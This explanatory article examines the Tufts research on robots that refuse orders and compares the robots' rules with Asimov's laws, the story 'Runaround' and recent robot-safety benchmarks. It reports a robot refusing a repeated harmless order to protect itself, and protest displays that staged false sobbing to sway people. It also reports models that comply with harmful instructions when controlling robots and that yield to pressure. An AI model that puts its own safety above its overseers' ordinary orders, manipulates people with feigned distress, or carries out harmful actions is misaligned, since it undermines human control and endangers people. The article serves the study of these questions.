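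Scheutz objected to the coverage in 2016, telling Digital Trends that catchy headlines ignored the key aspect of the research, which was to teach robots to reject orders that are not ethically sound, "and only those. Not to be disobedient in general." His point about general disobedience is fair, but "only those" is narrower than his own paper, in which a robot may also refuse because it does not know how to do something or because the speaker lacks the authority. Digital Trends then undercut his objection by displaying a version of his remark in which robots must learn to "disobey" such commands, although Scheutz had said "reject".

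By 2021 the researchers were using the journalists' word, "disobedience", in an academic paper as well. Briggs and colleagues, including Scheutz, wrote that people may find robots rejecting commands controversial because they know Asimov's Laws, "which would disallow such disobedience".

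## Whether the refusals broke Asimov's Second Law

On a plain reading of Asimov's laws, the robot at the table edge should have obeyed the order to "Walk forward". The Second Law lets a robot disobey an order only when obeying would break the First Law, which protects only humans, and nobody in the video was in danger. The robot refused twice because of a danger to itself, but self-protection is the Third Law and ranks below obedience.

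The conflict extends beyond one scene, because rule 6 treats harm to the robot the same way as harm to a person. Ackerman's remark that the Second and Third Laws "get switched" is nearly right, but the Tufts robot has no duty to protect itself, since danger only cancels an order. If nobody had spoken, nothing in the seven rules would have made the robot step back from the edge.

The webcomic xkcd's *The Three Laws of Robotics* shows a world in which self-protection outranks obedience. In the transcript on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily, a human orders a robot to explore Mars, and the robot laughs and refuses because it would die. The comic labels this a "frustrating world".

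### Three replies

In the filmed scene, the robot arguably kept the Second Law. It objected and gave a reason, but it walked after the person promised to catch it, and the law sets no time limit for obeying. The robot's rules for refusing orders still conflict with the law, because it walked only once the promise removed the danger from its reasoning. If the person had just repeated the order, the robot would have kept refusing, which Asimov's ranking of obedience above self-preservation doesn't allow.

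A better reply is that the objection was useful to the speaker, because an order to walk off a table is probably a mistake. Briggs and colleagues make this argument in their 2021 paper, using the example of a robot that someone orders off a tall cliff. If the order is a mistake, an objection alerts the speaker. If the speaker is malicious, a refusal still protects others who don't want to lose the robot, such as the organisation that owns it. The Second Law does not rank one human above another, so an owner's standing instruction to keep the robot intact might count as a competing order.

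But the argument from mistakes applies only to the first refusal. The robot had already told the person there was no support ahead when they repeated "Walk forward". So the second refusal, "But, it is unsafe", is hard to reconcile with the Second Law.

The robot did not literally break the Second Law, because Asimov's laws are fiction and Briggs and Scheutz did not install them in the robot. However, the rules it does follow are incompatible with Asimov's laws as worded.

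### Five orders under both sets of rules

The table applies the printed Tufts rules and the Three Laws to five orders. The results come from the wording of the rules, not from tests. The researchers filmed versions of only the first three orders. The table assumes that the speaker is the robot's supervisor but not its administrator, that the robot knows how to do each task, and that it has already detected any danger to itself.

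| Order | Tufts rules (2015) | Asimov's Three Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Walk off the table | Declines, because the robot might come to harm | Obeys, because self-protection gives way to an order |
| Walk off the table, after a promise to catch the robot | Obeys, because the promise counts as an exception | Obeys, and would have done so without the promise |
| Switch off obstacle detection | Declines, because only an administrator can order this | Obeys, unless a person could get hurt |
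| Injure someone | Declines, if the software has a rule that the act may cause harm | Refuses under the First Law |
| Enter danger to rescue someone | Declines, because the robot might come to harm | Goes, even without an order |

The refusal to switch off obstacle detection conflicts with the Second Law because it was based on the speaker's rank rather than on danger. Asimov's wording covers orders from "human beings" in general, so a stranger's order counts as much as a supervisor's.

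The agreement about injuring someone is weaker than it looks, because none of the seven rules Briggs and Scheutz print is about hitting. With only those rules, the robot could not work out that hitting a person might hurt them, so it would accept an order to do so if it knew how to hit.

The robot's rules differ most from Asimov's laws in the case of a rescue. Suppose a supervisor orders the robot into a fire to pull someone out. The order creates an obligation, but the fire might damage the robot, so rule 5 permits it to refrain and rule 1 produces no goal. The rules don't account for what will happen to the person if the robot stays where it is. Asimov's First Law does, because it covers inaction as well as action, so an Asimov robot would have to attempt the rescue even without an order. A speaker on HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) also distinguishes between the law's action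 and inaction parts.

In this case, the 2015 rules put the robot's safety ahead of a person's, so they are not simply a more cautious version of Asimov's. But the researchers wrote this one safety principle for one demonstration, and it would be unfair to read it as their view of rescues.

### "Runaround" and its rewriting

In Asimov's own story about obedience and self-protection, "Runaround", a robot fails to carry out an order. The story was published in 1942 and is set in 2015. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are trying to restart a mining station on Mercury and urgently need selenium. Donovan casually orders a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. The pool is dangerous to the robot, and Speedy's makers had strengthened its Third Law, which covers self-protection, because it was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strong self-protection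 balance each other, so Speedy circles there until Powell deliberately walks into danger and the First Law overrides both.

In the story, the laws have strengths as well as ranks, so a sufficiently expensive robot does not obey a sufficiently casual order. This slightly helps the Tufts robot's defenders, who can say that even Asimov let self-protection hold up an order. But the Tufts rules have no such strengths, so an order either produces a goal or doesn't, no matter how urgent the speaker sounds.

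Briggs and colleagues blame Speedy's predicament on poor communication rather than on the ranking of moral rules, and they rewrite the story in two versions. In the first, Speedy reports by radio that it cannot fetch the selenium because caustic vapours might damage it. Donovan asks whether it would fail if it went ahead, and Speedy replies that it would probably succeed but suffer damage. Donovan explains that without selenium they cannot restore power and may die, and Speedy answers, "Understood. I will proceed." In the second, Speedy consults geological charts before setting out and objects at once, and Donovan suggests other places to look.

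The first rewritten conversation resembles the one at the table, but the 2015 rules could not produce its ending. The promise to catch the robot removed the expected harm. Donovan's explanation leaves the harm in place, and Speedy goes because something more important is at stake. Under rule 1, Speedy would still be permitted to refrain, so it would stay put. Under Asimov's laws it would go, because the First Law outranks the Third.

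### Two statements about Asimov, and the word "disobedience"

Briggs and Scheutz have described Asimov's laws in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their Scientific American article, they wrote that common sense and Asimov's laws both suggest that robots "should have the capacity to question" orders that might harm people or damage the robots or their surroundings. In the 2021 paper, they and their co-authors wrote that the laws would forbid the "disobedience" of rejecting commands.

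The two statements differ partly because one is about questioning orders and the other is about rejecting them. A robot can question an order and still carry it out, which the Second Law permits. But the laws require a robot to reject an order to injure someone, so the 2021 sentence is too broad. The magazine article errs in the opposite direction on damage to the robot, which under the laws could justify questioning an order but not refusing it.

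The 2021 paper cites earlier work by two of its authors, Williams and Jackson, suggesting that a robot that asks for clarification of an improper order, instead of rejecting it outright, could influence the speaker and bystanders for the worse.

"Disobedience" fits only some of what the robots did. In the first reply at the table, the robot reported that it had tried and failed to carry out an order it had accepted. In the authority video, the speaker wasn't entitled to give the order, and people don't usually call it disobedience to refuse such an order. The word is defensible for the remaining reply, "But, it is unsafe", because a supervisor gave an ordinary order and the robot did not comply despite having an obligation to, although its own rules also permitted it to refrain. "Conditional refusal" would be more accurate, because the robot stated its objection and dropped it when the person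 answered it.

### The red-tower experiment

People who give orders to a protesting robot tend to see it as disobedient, according to the earlier soda-can study by Briggs and Scheutz in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (2014). An experimenter controlled the Nao robot from outside the room.

In the first experiment, 20 Tufts students each told the robot to knock down coloured towers. They had to have it knock down at least one and were told that more would be better. All ten students whose robot obeyed without protest had it knock down the red tower, compared with six of the ten whose robot protested. The students also rated the statement that the robot "appeared to disobey my commands" from 1 to 9. The average was 2.4 without protest and 6.2 with it, even though the protesting robot gave in to anyone who persisted. Students whose robot protested also rated it as understanding more,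 at 7.9 against 4.1.

Two follow-up groups met only protesting robots. In a group of 13, eight people left the red tower standing. In a group of 14, the protest came from a second robot that had supposedly watched the first one build the tower, and seven left it standing. The researchers found no significant difference in behaviour between the follow-up groups, which suggests that the protest mattered more than whose tower it was. (Their discussion section gives six of the 13 as having knocked the tower down, which conflicts with the results section. The Scientific American total of 12 out of 23 agrees with the results section.)

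The numbers are small. The researchers report p = 0.043 for the difference between ten out of ten and six out of ten, which is the one-sided result. A two-sided test gives about 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05. All the participants were students at one university, and little was at stake for them in knocking down the tower. Briggs and Scheutz doubted that many people would have spared it if they could have earned a sizable sum by knocking down all three.

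The protests were also untrue. The robot had not worked hard on anything, and its sobbing was staged. In the group of 13, those who knocked the tower down were more inclined to think that someone was controlling the robot remotely, and someone was in fact controlling it. One participant wrote afterwards that they would probably leave the tower standing next time because knocking it down had made the robot cry.

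Briggs and Scheutz had hoped that protests could dissuade people from unethical orders, but they warned that the same displays could distress people, encourage one-sided attachments to machines, or steer behaviour towards harmful ends. They urged researchers to "tread carefully" with emotional manipulation. In Scientific American they gave the example of a company using a robot's relationship with its owner to sell products. The table-edge robot's refusal is much easier to defend against a charge of manipulation, because its stated reason was true and the person could check it.

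### Asimov's laws in robotics now

For decades, nobody could have installed the Three Laws in a robot. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that roboticists explained in 2009 that this was because the laws are in English. Language models have removed that obstacle, since a robot's designer can now put rules in plain English into the model's instructions. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, call such a set of rules a constitution, and they tried using Asimov's laws as one.

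The researchers showed a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a range of situations and instructions from their test set, the ASIMOV Benchmark. They asked it whether each instruction violated the constitution and compared its answers with people's judgements of which instructions were undesirable. With the Three Laws as the constitution, its answers matched people's judgements 85.1% of the time. With no constitution, the figure was 83.6%, although the question was slightly different. They then told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still keeping to its constitution. Agreement under the Three Laws fell to 65.1%, for an average of 75.1% over the two conditions. The best constitution, which a model had generated and amended, averaged 84.3% but was about 300,000 characters long.

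So the Three Laws work tolerably as a prompt but add little to what the model already does. The test doesn't bear directly on the table-edge dispute, because it measures whether a model can recognise a bad instruction, not whether a robot would sacrifice itself to follow a harmless one. One of the generated constitutions forbids following unethical or harmful orders "even when such orders come from an authority figure". Sermanet and colleagues intend all these constitutions for research only.

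Researchers in this field still use Asimov's name more than his ranking of the laws. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another DeepMind test, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether the model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when uncertain. The first two resemble the Tufts conditions about permissibility and capacity. The test does not address who may give which orders, and *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, criticises it for not covering what a particular robot has authority to do at a particular site.

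Engineers rely on industrial safety standards instead of the Three Laws. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach: a model reasons about whether an action is safe, separate low-level systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance, and developers follow ISO standards. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, names two other standards that grade how reliable a safety function has to be, and describes gaps that AI systems must close to meet them.

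Recent tests suggest that the more pressing problem is robots that obey too readily. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), researchers gave models harmful instructions as text and then through a robot's controls. The models refused 73% of the text requests but only 19% when controlling a simulated robot. Two models that had refused 76% and 100% of the text requests did not refuse in any of 201 trials on a real robot.

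Training can help robots avoid unsafe tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) reports that a real robot arm trained only on safe tasks completed 39.6% of matched unsafe ones. After training that included refusals, it completed 0.4%, and its success on safe tasks hardly changed. However, the arm may have failed at some unsafe tasks only because it was clumsy, for example by missing a grasp.

The model in that arm turns images and instructions directly into movement, so it produces no explanation when it stops. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), which tests such models on household hazards, therefore counts one as declining if its gripper stays within 3 cm of the starting point and touches nothing. A person watching could not tell what to fix. The 2015 Nao did better on this point because it explained its refusals with sentences people had written for it.

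*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), which cites Briggs and Scheutz, presents the closest modern counterpart to the table-edge conversation, a benchmark of eleven tasks. Each task pairs an innocent instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as putting away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. Across six current models, the rate of hazardous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. The increase came from the models with published weights, and the three closed models showed no measurable change.

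When a model declined, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times, starting with reassurance, as the person at the table did. For instance, the operator told one model that the fridge was "fine" for a *Salmonella* culture. The person at the table offered to change the situation by saying "I will catch you", but the operator's replies gave no new information about the hazard. Alt found that models gave in to such pressure about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.
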